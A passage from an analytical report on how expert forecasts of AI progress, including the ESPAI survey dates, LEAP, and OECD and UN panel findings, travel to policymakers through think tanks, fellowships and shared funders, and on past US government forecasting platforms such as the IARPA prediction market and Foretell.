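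The OECD treats all four scenarios as plausible and attaches no probabilities, and Bengio's team adds that there is "little expert consensus" about which is most likely. This is a reasonable way to start planning. The science ministry with the ten-year review clause could check whether its law would still work in each scenario. But it eventually has to decide how much money and parliamentary time to spend on each, and the scenarios don't help with that. Its staff may divide their attention equally, or settle on a scenario in the middle because it feels moderate.

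LEAP's forecasts for its own three scenarios could have served as rough weights for the OECD's, although the two sets of scenarios differed. The safety report covers evidence published before December 2025. Until about then, the Forecasting Research Institute wrongly presented its 23% figure for rapid progress as a probability, so copying it would have put a mistake into a document for over 30 governments.

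Scenarios without probabilities are also hard to discard when new evidence counts against them. In the first scenario, progress halts soon after 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in FrontierMath scores from about 25% to 88%. A forecaster who had given that scenario a 15% chance would have had to lower the estimate by the summer of 2026, but the printed version is still one of four scenarios that look equally plausible.

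### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI in 2025. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel, whose job includes documenting where scientists agree and disagree. The main text of its preliminary report gives no date for AGI and cites no timeline survey. It mentions AGI only in a paragraph on what people have meant by "artificial intelligence".

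The United Nations panel describes how AI may develop under the headings "short-term", "medium-term" and "long-term". It puts networks of cooperating AI agents in the medium term and self-improving ones in the long term, but it doesn't give years for any of the headings, so the science ministry couldn't tell whether its 2034 review would fall in the medium or long term.

In the same passage, the panel cites a foresight study from the AI Alliance Network for a point about shortages of energy and good data. The network's researchers consulted more than 270 AI researchers from 36 countries through group sessions and interviews. The panel also reports METR's trend of task lengths doubling every four to seven months, and concludes that if this continues, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. In February, Bengio's team had given a specific year for a similar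 projection.

The panel does quote numerical expert forecasts for the economy. They come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters about the United States. The relevant measure is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that extra workers and equipment can't explain.

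In the panel's main text, the median forecast is that AI will add about 1.2% a year to productivity by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI progress is rapid. A footnote gives the same 1.2% as the economists' median forecast for overall productivity growth. These are very different claims, because productivity would probably grow somewhat without AI.

The difference matters because the panel compares this figure with an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. Growth of 1.2% a year adds up to about 6% over five years. If all of that comes from AI, the survey's median is more than six times the economist's estimate, in half the time. If the 1.2% includes growth from all causes, the two may not conflict. The footnote is probably right, since it states the measure more exactly, but an official is more likely to read the main text.

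The two international reports aren't independent, so a view that appears in both gives officials less evidence than it would if the reports were separate. Karger and colleagues include several staff of the Forecasting Research Institute, so both reports got expert forecasts from the same organisation. Bengio is chair or co-chair of both, and two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report. The panel cites that report several times, including for the observation that AI achieved gold-medal scores in a mathematics olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted.

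Neither report bases a policy recommendation on a forecast. Bengio's team makes no specific recommendations, and the UN panel has to stay "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Both still come close to giving advice. For example, Bengio and colleagues call contingency planning across several scenarios "essential", but they base this on how uncertain the future is rather than on any one forecast.

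Politicians are free to go further. At the launch of the UN report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He argued that the longer AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have in the outcome. The United Nations also announced that more than 30 panel members would attend a meeting on AI governance in Geneva that July, where officials would have a chance to question them. This is good evidence that the report reached people in government, but Guterres hardly needed a productivity forecast to make his argument.

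### A review that quotes both ESPAI dates

RAND started its review of AGI forecasting itself and funded it from its own income and donations, so the review isn't an official report. Its advice on using forecasts is addressed mainly to US policymakers. But it is the only one of the three 2026 documents with ESPAI's results in its summary. Sarma and colleagues give 2047 as the date for HLMI and note that the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 in a year.

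Their explanation of the gap is wrong, however. They write that the later date "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". ESPAI's question was about feasibility and left adoption out. An official who relied on RAND's summary could conclude that machines able to do every job will exist by 2047 and that employers will then take another 69 years to use them. The respondents never forecast that. (Large language models did most of the drafting for the review, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

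Its recommendations don't depend on either date, 2047 or 2116. Sarma's team advises governments to use forecasts to build scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also suggest that officials should rethink any assumption that AGI is far away if AI completes several-week software projects without help or automates more than half of AI research.

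| Document | Forecasts cited | Main figures repeated | Wording of disagreement | Does a recommendation rest on a forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2016 | Müller and Bostrom's survey | Half of respondents see at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 | Predictions "highly uncertain" | No, but the committee recommends tracking milestones |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute studies, METR's trend, OECD scenarios | 75% on FrontierMath by 2030; a 20% or 8% chance of much faster progress | "Little expert consensus" on the path to 2030 | No policy recommendations |
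| United Nations panel, July 2026 | Karger and colleagues, METR and Epoch AI trends, a foresight study; no timeline survey | Productivity growth of 1.2% a year by 2030 | Economic forecasts "span an order of magnitude" | No, the panel may not prescribe policy |
| Sarma and colleagues, 2026 | ESPAI, forecasting platforms, trend models | 2047 and 2116 | Definitions explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it | Only on the range of forecasts, not on one date |

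### What "experts disagree" leaves out

In their section on capabilities by 2030, Bengio's team write "experts disagree" seven times, once in a heading. The experts disagree about whether growth in computing power and data can continue, whether AI's reasoning skills will carry over from mathematics and programming to other fields, and how quickly businesses will adopt the results. The team give numbers for only one of the seven disagreements, the 20% and 8% for much faster progress.

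In the other six cases, a reader can't tell an even split from a few dissenters. Suppose the science ministry asks ten experts how likely it is that AI will be able to do most office work by 2034. They might all say 30%, or three might say 90% and seven say 4%, which also averages about 30%. In the first case, the ministry gains little by consulting more experts, because they all share the same doubt. In the second, it should find out what the three know, or think they know, that the seven don't. The ministry can't tell these cases apart from the average alone. If it hears only that experts disagree, it can rule out the first case but won't know that anyone said 90%.

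The phrase also leaves out how unsure each expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts across LEAP's questions to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

For example, two experts might forecast an AI model's score on a test. One expects 40 and the other 60, and each thinks the result could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Statisticians measure spread by variance, which here is the square of a typical error. The experts' doubt about their own forecasts contributes 10 squared, or 100. Their disagreement contributes another 100, because each forecast is 10 points from the average of 50. The total is 200, and half of it would remain even if the experts agreed completely. An official who hears only that they disagree might reasonably think that the answer is known and that the problem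 is working out whom to trust.

Sarma and colleagues argue that decision makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. Bengio's team nearly do this in their section on jobs. They say economists disagree largely about whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people, but also about how fast AI will progress and be adopted. A labour ministry can use this explanation because it can monitor the cost of AI and how many firms use it.

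The United Nations panel similarly notes in its footnote on productivity that most of the disagreement in the survey by Karger's team is within the scenarios for AI progress, not between them. Experts who assume the same pace of progress still give very different economic forecasts, so learning how fast AI will improve would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

The panel also says that the debate isn't about "whether AI advances", but that doesn't follow from the survey. The survey shows that fast and slow progress lead to fairly similar productivity forecasts, so experts may still disagree strongly about the pace of AI without adding much to the spread in those forecasts.

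Panels probably prefer words to distributions for practical reasons. Reviewers from governments, companies and campaign groups read the drafts of the safety report, and few of them could object to a statement that experts disagree. Governments didn't dictate the wording, though, since their nominees gave only technical advice and the writers had full control of the text. The UN panel's members likewise published a text that none of them had to endorse in every detail.

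A panel can also report a survey's numbers without adopting them as its own. Bengio's team did this with the 20% and the 8% in two sentences. Giving the range of the middle half of the answers would take perhaps one more. That sentence would be more useful to an official deciding between a four-year and a ten-year review than another warning that the future is uncertain.

### What citation counts measure

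Opening documents one at a time is slow, so people who study research impact often use databases. Overton collects policy documents and matches their references to academic papers. Altmetric counts mentions of a paper in sources including news stories, social media and policy documents. Searching either database for the ESPAI papers would give a count, but the documents above show several ways that count could mislead.

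The same work can appear under more than one entry. The UN panel's reference list includes the survey by Karger's team twice, once as a National Bureau of Economic Research paper and once under the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute. The list also includes the 2026 safety report twice. ESPAI's 2023 round exists as both a preprint and a journal article, so searching for only one could miss documents that cite the other.

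A report may also cite a survey for something other than its forecasts. The United Nations panel cites one version of Karger's survey for its productivity figures and the other to support the general statement that AI has "large positive potential". It also cites the AI Alliance Network's foresight study for the claim that traditional policymaking hasn't kept up with AI. A citation database counts all of these equally. It would also count RAND's citation of ESPAI as a success, even though RAND's summary misdescribes one of the two questions.

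Citation counts also miss some uses of the forecasts. A civil servant who takes the 20% chance of much faster progress from the safety report will probably cite that report, not the pilot study behind the figure. If the figure goes into a confidential briefing, neither work gets a public citation. There could be more of this uncounted use than published citations, or almost none, and we can't tell which from the databases.

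Overton also includes think tank publications, so a high score may mostly reflect policy researchers citing one another. For ESPAI, the list of documents from such a search would be more useful than the total, because a reader could check whether a government department wrote each one, which of the two dates it quotes, and whether a different date would change anything in it.

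## The organisations that carry forecasts to officials

Officials often learn about AI forecasts from intermediaries that turn research into advice for government. These include think tanks, advocacy groups, fellowship programmes and some forecasters. They choose which forecasts to pass on to officials and usually suggest how to respond.

Suppose a think tank wants the science ministry to review its AI law after four years instead of ten. It could take the 2023 ESPAI survey, choose HLMI over full automation of labour, and quote 2027, the year for a 10% chance. It would then tell the ministry that there is a one-in-ten chance that machines will outperform people at every task at least seven years before the first review, add its recommendation, and ask for a meeting. A trade association that preferred ten years could just as accurately quote 2116, the same survey's year for a 50% chance of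 full automation of labour.

### A workshop of forecasters and former officials

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, held a three-hour online workshop on whether the US government would build the first very powerful AI system itself. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that IAPS listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy who had worked at places such as the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency. RAND supplied a facilitator.

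Participants gave their probabilities and reasons, read everyone else's, which were listed under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, talked with each other, and then gave final answers. IAPS averaged the final answers without asking the group to agree.

Participants in the workshop had to assume that, by the end of 2035, somebody in the United States would build an AI system that speeds up research on AI algorithms tenfold. On that assumption, they gave an average probability of 34% that a government-led project would build and acquire the first such system, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. A project counted as government-led only if officials controlled when training started and stopped and the government acquired the finished model. Close supervision of a private company wasn't enough. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%.

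An adviser could easily find a different number. IAPS had collected 35 past US technologies in five groups, and its statistical tool gave a 59% chance of a government-led project when all the groups counted equally. The result depends heavily on which group is used, since the government led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the notable AI developments. Metaculus gave 13% for a "government project" that produces "transformative AI". These forecasts use different definitions, so they don't strictly conflict, but an official who received only one of them could expect a state AI project or dismiss the idea, depending on which one it was.

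IAPS recommended preparing for both government-led and private development. It based this advice on the participants' uncertainty, and an average forecast of 20% or 50% would have supported the same advice. It also hoped to help other policy researchers choose what to work on, since some had already assumed that a government project was likely. A forecast used this way reaches officials only through another think tank.

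### A scenario exercise without officials

Metaculus ran a two-day workshop called AI Pathways in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an advocacy group. FLI had recently published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing leading AI systems. About 20 people attended the workshop, including technical experts, policy experts and some of Metaculus's best forecasters.

The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. With the experts' help, they chose the roughly twenty developments most likely to lead to any of the scenarios, and matched them with US policies and agreements between AI companies. Small teams then forecast what those measures would do. For example, they gauged the effect of policies on AI hardware by estimating the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the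 forefront of AI in 2030. The median estimates were 51% and 68% for the two cases they compared.

On average, only five or six people answered each question. With five answers, the median is the third-highest, so one person changing their answer can move it a lot. Metaculus warned readers that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience" and weren't fully authoritative.

AI Pathways was meant to support US policymakers, and its participants rehearsed choices that officials would have to make. The organisers' account doesn't name any policymakers who attended, or any agency that asked for the results, so apparently no officials took part. The organisers announced another workshop for June and invited comments on how useful the project was.

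### A forum in the US Capitol

Two members of Congress, Democratic Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, attended a forum on AGI in the Capitol on 18 September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists organised it in partnership with FLI, which also provided funding. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports about 80 participants from government, national security bodies, universities, companies and civil society.

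The forecasts had lost most of their detail by the time they reached participants. A paper that participants received in advance cites a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, to support the statement that many researchers take seriously the idea of AI rapidly improving itself. It cites a literature review by Epoch AI, among other sources, for the statement that forecasts range from the next decade to later this century and beyond. Neither statement includes a survey's median or a description of what its respondents were forecasting.

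The federation's summary of the discussion on timelines takes its dates from individuals rather than surveys. It cites the view of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AGI could arrive this decade, and a social media post in which the AI critic Gary Marcus estimates ten to twenty years. Some participants warned against basing policy on any single estimate. Others pointed out that experts' forecasts had become shorter over time, and the federation's argument for planning early relies on this trend more than on any particular year.

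The participants largely agreed on "no-regrets" actions, steps that would be worth taking whenever AGI arrived. The federation listed six policy options, including government testing of AI systems, war games, and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. If a policy is worthwhile at any date, a better forecast won't change whether to adopt it, but could affect how much to spend and how soon to act.

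The forum met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This probably made officials more willing to speak, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether Foster or Lieu supported any of the options. The federation notes that its list doesn't imply endorsement by anyone who attended. The report's conclusion doesn't mention any resulting bill, hearing or agency decision. Its opening page describes a different event, a June roundtable on AI and biology, probably because somebody reused text from another report in the series.

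### Briefings and written evidence

Forecasters can also brief officials themselves. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, a reply to a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says the institute has given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office (which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He says it has also advised senior US national security officials and that its work on AI and biological risk has affected important decisions, but that he can't share most of the details.

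This is reasonable evidence that some officials have seen the institute's forecasts. It doesn't show which forecasts they saw, how senior they were, or what they did afterwards.

Written evidence to a legislature is easier to check than a private briefing, which may be more candid but leaves no comparable record. Epoch AI, which studies and forecasts trends in AI, submitted evidence on language models to a House of Lords inquiry in 2023. Parliamentary committees normally publish such submissions, so readers can compare them with the committee's final report.

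### Lending people to government

An organisation can also lend its staff to government. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that some of its staff worked on secondment at the UK science department and the OECD. Two of them supported the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit. GovAI's account of these secondments doesn't mention the OECD's four AI scenarios for 2030, so it is unclear whether the secondees contributed to them.

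Secondees can have a lot of influence that doesn't show up in citations. For example, they can correct a misquoted date in a draft, or tell a colleague why ESPAI's two dates are so far apart. GovAI doesn't describe any such case.

GovAI also makes forecasts and translates them into terms that officials use. In December 2025 its researcher Luca Righetti considered what would happen if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks. He estimated that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. He expressed this increase as 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

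A finance ministry can compare those figures with other risks much more easily than it can a forecast of laboratory skills. But the figure of 12,000 is an average over many years. Dividing it by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, and most years would have no epidemic. An official who planned for 12,000 deaths every year would be unprepared for an epidemic of that size.

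The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a US nonprofit, funds longer placements. According to a job listing at Rutgers University, it offers its next fellows one or two years of funding for full-time policy jobs in federal agencies, congressional offices or think tanks, starting in 2027. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said that fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training, and then they and the host offices choose each other. The fellow and the host decide what the fellow will work on.

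Horizon influences the use of forecasts less directly than a briefing does, because it supplies people and leaves them to decide which research to use. Zwetsloot's examples of their work include checking AI tools for fairness, studying biotechnology in Russia, and helping to run a federal programme of free COVID tests, none of which involves a timeline survey.

### Shared funders

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker run by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, recommended a two-year grant of $1,071,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a panel of AI experts. The panel's subjects were to include AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects, so this was presumably part of the money behind LEAP. Open Philanthropy has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It also funds some of the organisations that advise governments on AI:

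| Organisation or event | What it provides | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasts and briefings | $1,071,000 from Open Philanthropy for the expert panel |
| GovAI | Research, fellowships and secondments | Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, among others; it spent $11.9 million in 2025 |
| Horizon | Fellows for government offices and think tanks | About $2.9 million at the start from Open Philanthropy; $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another Moskovitz organisation |
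| Federation of American Scientists' AGI forum | A meeting and a list of policy options | FLI |

The figures for Horizon come from the Washington Examiner article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon's other donors include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

Some people also work for more than one of these organisations. Righetti, who started GovAI's team on AI threats, is a senior adviser to the Forecasting Research Institute and helped write its study of biological risk. Jason Matheny, who runs RAND, once sat on Horizon's advisory board and founded the Georgetown University think tank where Zwetsloot used to work. RAND hosts Horizon fellows, and some of its staff answer LEAP's surveys.

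Suppose the science ministry hears from three sources, a LEAP briefing, a seconded researcher and a visiting fellow, that AI may soon do most research. If all three rely on the same survey, the ministry has only one opinion, though it might reasonably count three. A shared funder makes that more likely. The sources could still have reached the same view independently, so the ministry would have to ask where each one got the forecast.

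Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. It had invited proposals for AI tools that make forecasts or support sound reasoning, and had planned to award about $8–10 million. On 25 February it added a notice to its *Request for Proposals* saying that it was winding down the fund and would probably support fewer projects than it had announced. It says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as one on advanced AI.

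AI forecasting may therefore lose less funding than forecasting in general, but it will have to compete with other AI projects, such as safety research or training for officials, whose benefits may be easier to show.

### The dispute over independence

In October 2023 Politico reported on Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington, as part of a series by Brendan Bordelon (*Catalogue of Politico reports and other cited articles*). According to Fortune's (2023) summary, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune described this influence as covert and pointed to the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to AI's long-term risks, and some AI experts thought this would leave too little attention for the harm AI was already causing.

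If the critics are right, the same funder, worried about future AI, could pay for a forecasting survey, the think tank that interprets it and the adviser who explains it to a senator. The senator might then hear about the forecasts only from people with no reason to question them.

In 2025, the Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, along with placements in the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that the AI industry was placing staff in Congress who might write laws about it, and called this a conflict of interest.

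The argument became more political in September 2026, and its main target was effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported work on AI risk. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that senior figures in the Trump administration had begun attacking the movement. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), critics of those attacks said the administration was distracting people from growing public concern about AI.

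The critics also disagree about whether connections to AI companies produce too much alarm about AI or too little resistance to it. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) linked groups that warn about AI to allies of an AI company. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an October article in a Stanford student publication, Wang (2026) alleged a premeditated campaign for a government-imposed slowdown. In November, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism was too close to AI companies to oppose them.

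Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Open Philanthropy had been "hands-off" from the start and that he ran the fellowship independently. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular policies. Horizon later told the Examiner that its fellows and donors hold a wide range of political views, that it doesn't select fellows for ideology, and that the host offices direct their work. A person close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and the Examiner noted that some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI.

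The shared money and personnel are well documented, and Horizon doesn't deny where its money came from. There is much less evidence that these ties changed any advice. The Examiner's most suggestive case is Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced a bill on chip exports that later became part of the Senate's defence bill. While the fellow was there, and before drafting the bill, Banks's office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. Banks's office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Even if the fellow did help, the bill was about who could buy advanced chips and needn't have depended on a forecast of AGI.

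The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts were often not alarming, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply produce alarming numbers to suit Open Philanthropy. The institute's chief executive writes that he was surprised by how few experts predicted the kind of transformation that people in AI safety often discuss. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. A commenter under his post remembered the figure as 1% and called even that "ludicrous" because it was so low.

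A funder can still influence what officials hear by choosing the questions. A panel asked mostly about AI's future abilities will produce reports about those abilities, even if its members are sceptical. An official worried about biased hiring software would need someone to fund a survey on that subject.

### Whether meetings do more than publications

Intermediaries often assume, with good reason, that direct contact with officials achieves more than publishing a report. In a meeting, officials can ask about the decision they face, and forecasters can correct misunderstandings. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive finds that forecasts of what a policy would do often help decision makers most, and that decision makers want to use confidential documents, which a published survey can't accommodate. The study of Canadian social scientists by Landry and colleagues also found that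 the main barrier was getting results to users.

But the best-documented example in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* depended largely on a published study. Forecasters in the institute's tournament on existential risk expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years. Coefficient Giving then invited proposals for better tests and cited the tournament in its public announcement. The institute says it heard privately that the forecasts had played a part in the decision. No government briefing has so far been linked to a specific decision by a public citation. However, Coefficient Giving is a charity that already funded the institute and liked using forecasts.

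The IAPS workshop offers slight evidence on whether conversation changes minds. IAPS reports that the discussion mostly didn't move participants far from their first estimates, which explained about 90% of the variation in their final ones. The 90% figure alone wouldn't rule out a large change, because it would have been 100% if everyone had raised their estimate by ten points. The participants were specialists who had presumably thought about the question before. An official with no settled view might be easier to persuade, but probably couldn't spare three hours for a discussion.

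Comparing officials who had briefings with those who didn't wouldn't show whether the briefings made a difference either. Agencies that invite forecasters are probably already interested in AI, and might have acted the same way after reading a report.

Most claims of success come from the organisations themselves or people who support them. The Forecasting Research Institute shares its confidential case studies mainly with its funders, who judge whether the work was worthwhile. They see more than the public does, but they also have a record of grants to defend. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page for potential donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. GovAI says about 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. These are useful facts about careers, but they don't show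 whether anyone made a better decision. (GovAI's report also gives two totals for its 2025 fellows, 74 in the director's introduction and 81 in the main text.)

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the post that prompted the chief executive's reply, argues that nearly $100 million from effective altruists has produced few tangible benefits. Its writer was once the top-ranked forecaster on the platform Manifold and would gain status if forecasting proved useful. In the discussion that followed, someone who works on a social science forecasting platform was confident that organisations that together spend over $100 billion a year are interested in forecasts, but she expected the vast majority to do nothing substantive with them. She suggested finding out which parts of an organisation's work use forecasts, and then how much the forecasts change what the organisation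 does.

Journalists investigating Horizon don't depend on its funders, but they also rely on the number of fellows in important offices, which doesn't show what the fellows changed. They cite it as evidence of influence, much as supporters cite it as evidence of success.

In a fairer test, researchers would send the same forecast to many legislators' offices and offer a briefing to a randomly chosen half. They could then compare the questions that legislators in each half ask at hearings and the amendments they propose. Three government agencies would be far too few, but the US Congress has 535 voting members, each with an office.

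## Forecasting run by governments or built for them

Some governments have run their own forecasting platforms, and outsiders built another for which US officials were meant to choose the questions. This should make forecasts more useful, because officials can ask about decisions they face. The American platforms collected nearly 400,000 forecasts, but there is little public evidence that anyone in government used them.

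### The US intelligence prediction market

People in a prediction market trade shares in future events. For example, a share might pay $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a given date. If traders will pay 60 cents for it, the price implies a chance of about 60%. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a market in world events in 2003 but closed it the same year, after a controversy about betting on national security.

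In 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, tried a prediction market again. The market ran on a classified network, and traders used points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts before the funding ran out in 2020.

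From 2010 to 2015 IARPA also ran a contest in which research teams competed to get the most accurate forecasts from volunteers. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, asked people directly for probabilities and gave extra weight to the most accurate forecasters, whom it called superforecasters. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that the team beat the classified market by 25–30%, citing an interview with Philip Tetlock, who co-led the team.

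### The market against analysts' reports

A 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner compared the classified market with the agencies' ordinary written work. They chose 41 reports from 2012 to 2014 that were well regarded inside the agencies, and turned statements in them into 99 questions with checkable answers. In an example they invented, a statement that a country is at greater risk of widespread violence becomes a question about whether two groups will clash before a certain date, with at least 100 deaths within a week.

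The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. Stastny and Lehner compared these estimates with the market's probability on the day each analyst answered. They measured how far each forecast was from the outcome. For example, a forecast of 70% is off by 30 points if the event happens and by 70 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Average error |
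|---|---|
| Prediction market | 30.2 points |
| The readers' own estimates before opening the report | 37.1 points |
| The report's forecast, adjusted by the readers for recent events | 39.4 points |
| The report's forecast as written | 41.6 points |

The traders had the advantage of newer information, because their questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But the market's lead was no bigger on questions with longer delays, and most of it remained when readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for recent events. Newer information therefore probably explains only a small part of the lead.

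Converting the reports' words into numbers is a bigger problem. For 83 of the questions, at least two analysts estimated the probability that the report implied, and on 22 of those their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. Some of the error in the table may therefore come from how the analysts read the reports, not from what the reports' writers meant. That hardly makes the reports more useful to officials, who have to interpret the same vague sentences. US intelligence standards allow "likely" to mean anything from 55% to 80%.

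In the commentary *Too Soon to Tell*, Mandel (2019) pointed out that traditional reports also combine several analysts' views. The study therefore can't show that the market was better because it pooled opinions.

The market wasn't especially reliable either. Of the 15 events it gave a chance of around 70%, only four happened. An official who prepared for all 15 would have wasted most of the effort. Still, the market was more accurate than the reports officials were already reading, so poor accuracy alone doesn't convincingly explain what happened next.

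### Ten or twenty citations

One person Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market during its existence. That is about one citation for every 10,000 to 19,000 forecasts. No interviewee knew of any attempt to include results from the Good Judgment Project's method in a finished report.

The market never had a permanent owner. IARPA develops new methods, so it needed another office to run the finished system. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took over the market but later handed it back. IARPA then decided that running an established system was outside its remit.

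Samotin's team interviewed 25 national security professionals and sorted their answers under five possible obstacles. The most common was bureaucratic politics (60%), followed by decision makers' lack of interest in probabilities (56%) and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were (48%). Only 8% suggested that the market was hard to use.

These percentages are less reliable than they look because they come from answers to a question about how to help new forecasting projects outlast the research stage, which would tend to prompt talk of budgets and mandates. Some interviewees did speak directly about the market. One, explaining why forecasting platforms had played no part in their work as an analyst, recalled seeing the people on them as bored colleagues without "an actual job".

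Ciocca and colleagues also report on 25 interviews, probably the same ones, since the two publications share an author and some quotations match. They found that officials wanted forecasts as percentages. This can be reconciled with the 56%, since people can prefer numbers to words and still seldom need either. One interviewee told Samotin's team that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether something has a 20% or 40% chance of happening.

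### Foretell and its questions about AI

The classified market covered world events in general. In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) started Foretell, a public platform about technology and security, with AI as one of its main subjects. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) explains how it worked. At the time, Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students.

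CSET began with three scenarios for 2025, which differed in the level of tension between the United States and China and in how well the American AI industry was doing. In one, the economy has deteriorated and AI companies rely more on defence money. In another, tensions have eased and AI companies employ people worldwide. Page and colleagues argued that these futures need different policies on matters such as export controls and immigration, so officials would benefit from knowing which was becoming more likely.

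CSET asked the crowd about things that would soon be measured, such as trade figures and the value of the Pentagon's AI contracts, rather than about the scenarios themselves, because people forecast badly when a question is vague and distant. It looked for forecasts that broke with past trends.

CSET calculated how far the crowd's forecasts departed from historical trends. The crowd predicted that trade between the United States and China would total $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion less than the roughly $647 billion expected from extending the trend. CSET divided this difference by $156 billion, the width of the plausible range based on past figures, to get a "trend departure" of 0.9. It did the same for Chinese holders of a visa for exceptional talent, American opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. The average of the four was 0.6, which CSET interpreted as a sign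 of rising tension.

CSET decided what counted as tension when it combined the crowd's forecasts into a score. Page and colleagues show that giving trade half the weight and the flights a tenth would raise the score from 0.6 to 0.8. An official who received only the score could not tell how much of it came from the forecasters and how much from the choice of weights.

An early CSET analysis of 16 finished questions found signs that the crowd could tell when a trend was about to break. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Page's team wrote that a larger version would flourish "with sufficient policymaker interest", which CSET still hoped to attract at that stage.

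### Policymakers choose the questions

Foretell's successor tried to involve that audience from the start. In January 2022, Foretell became part of INFER, a programme run by the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security and the software company Cultivate Labs. Russell (2022) told forecasters in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* that US policymakers would define the questions and that the answers would "directly support future policy guidance and resource decisions".

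The plans also included letting officials make forecasts themselves. Ciocca and colleagues reported that two more platforms, for civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence community, should follow later in 2022. On average, their interviewees saw a 74% chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years.

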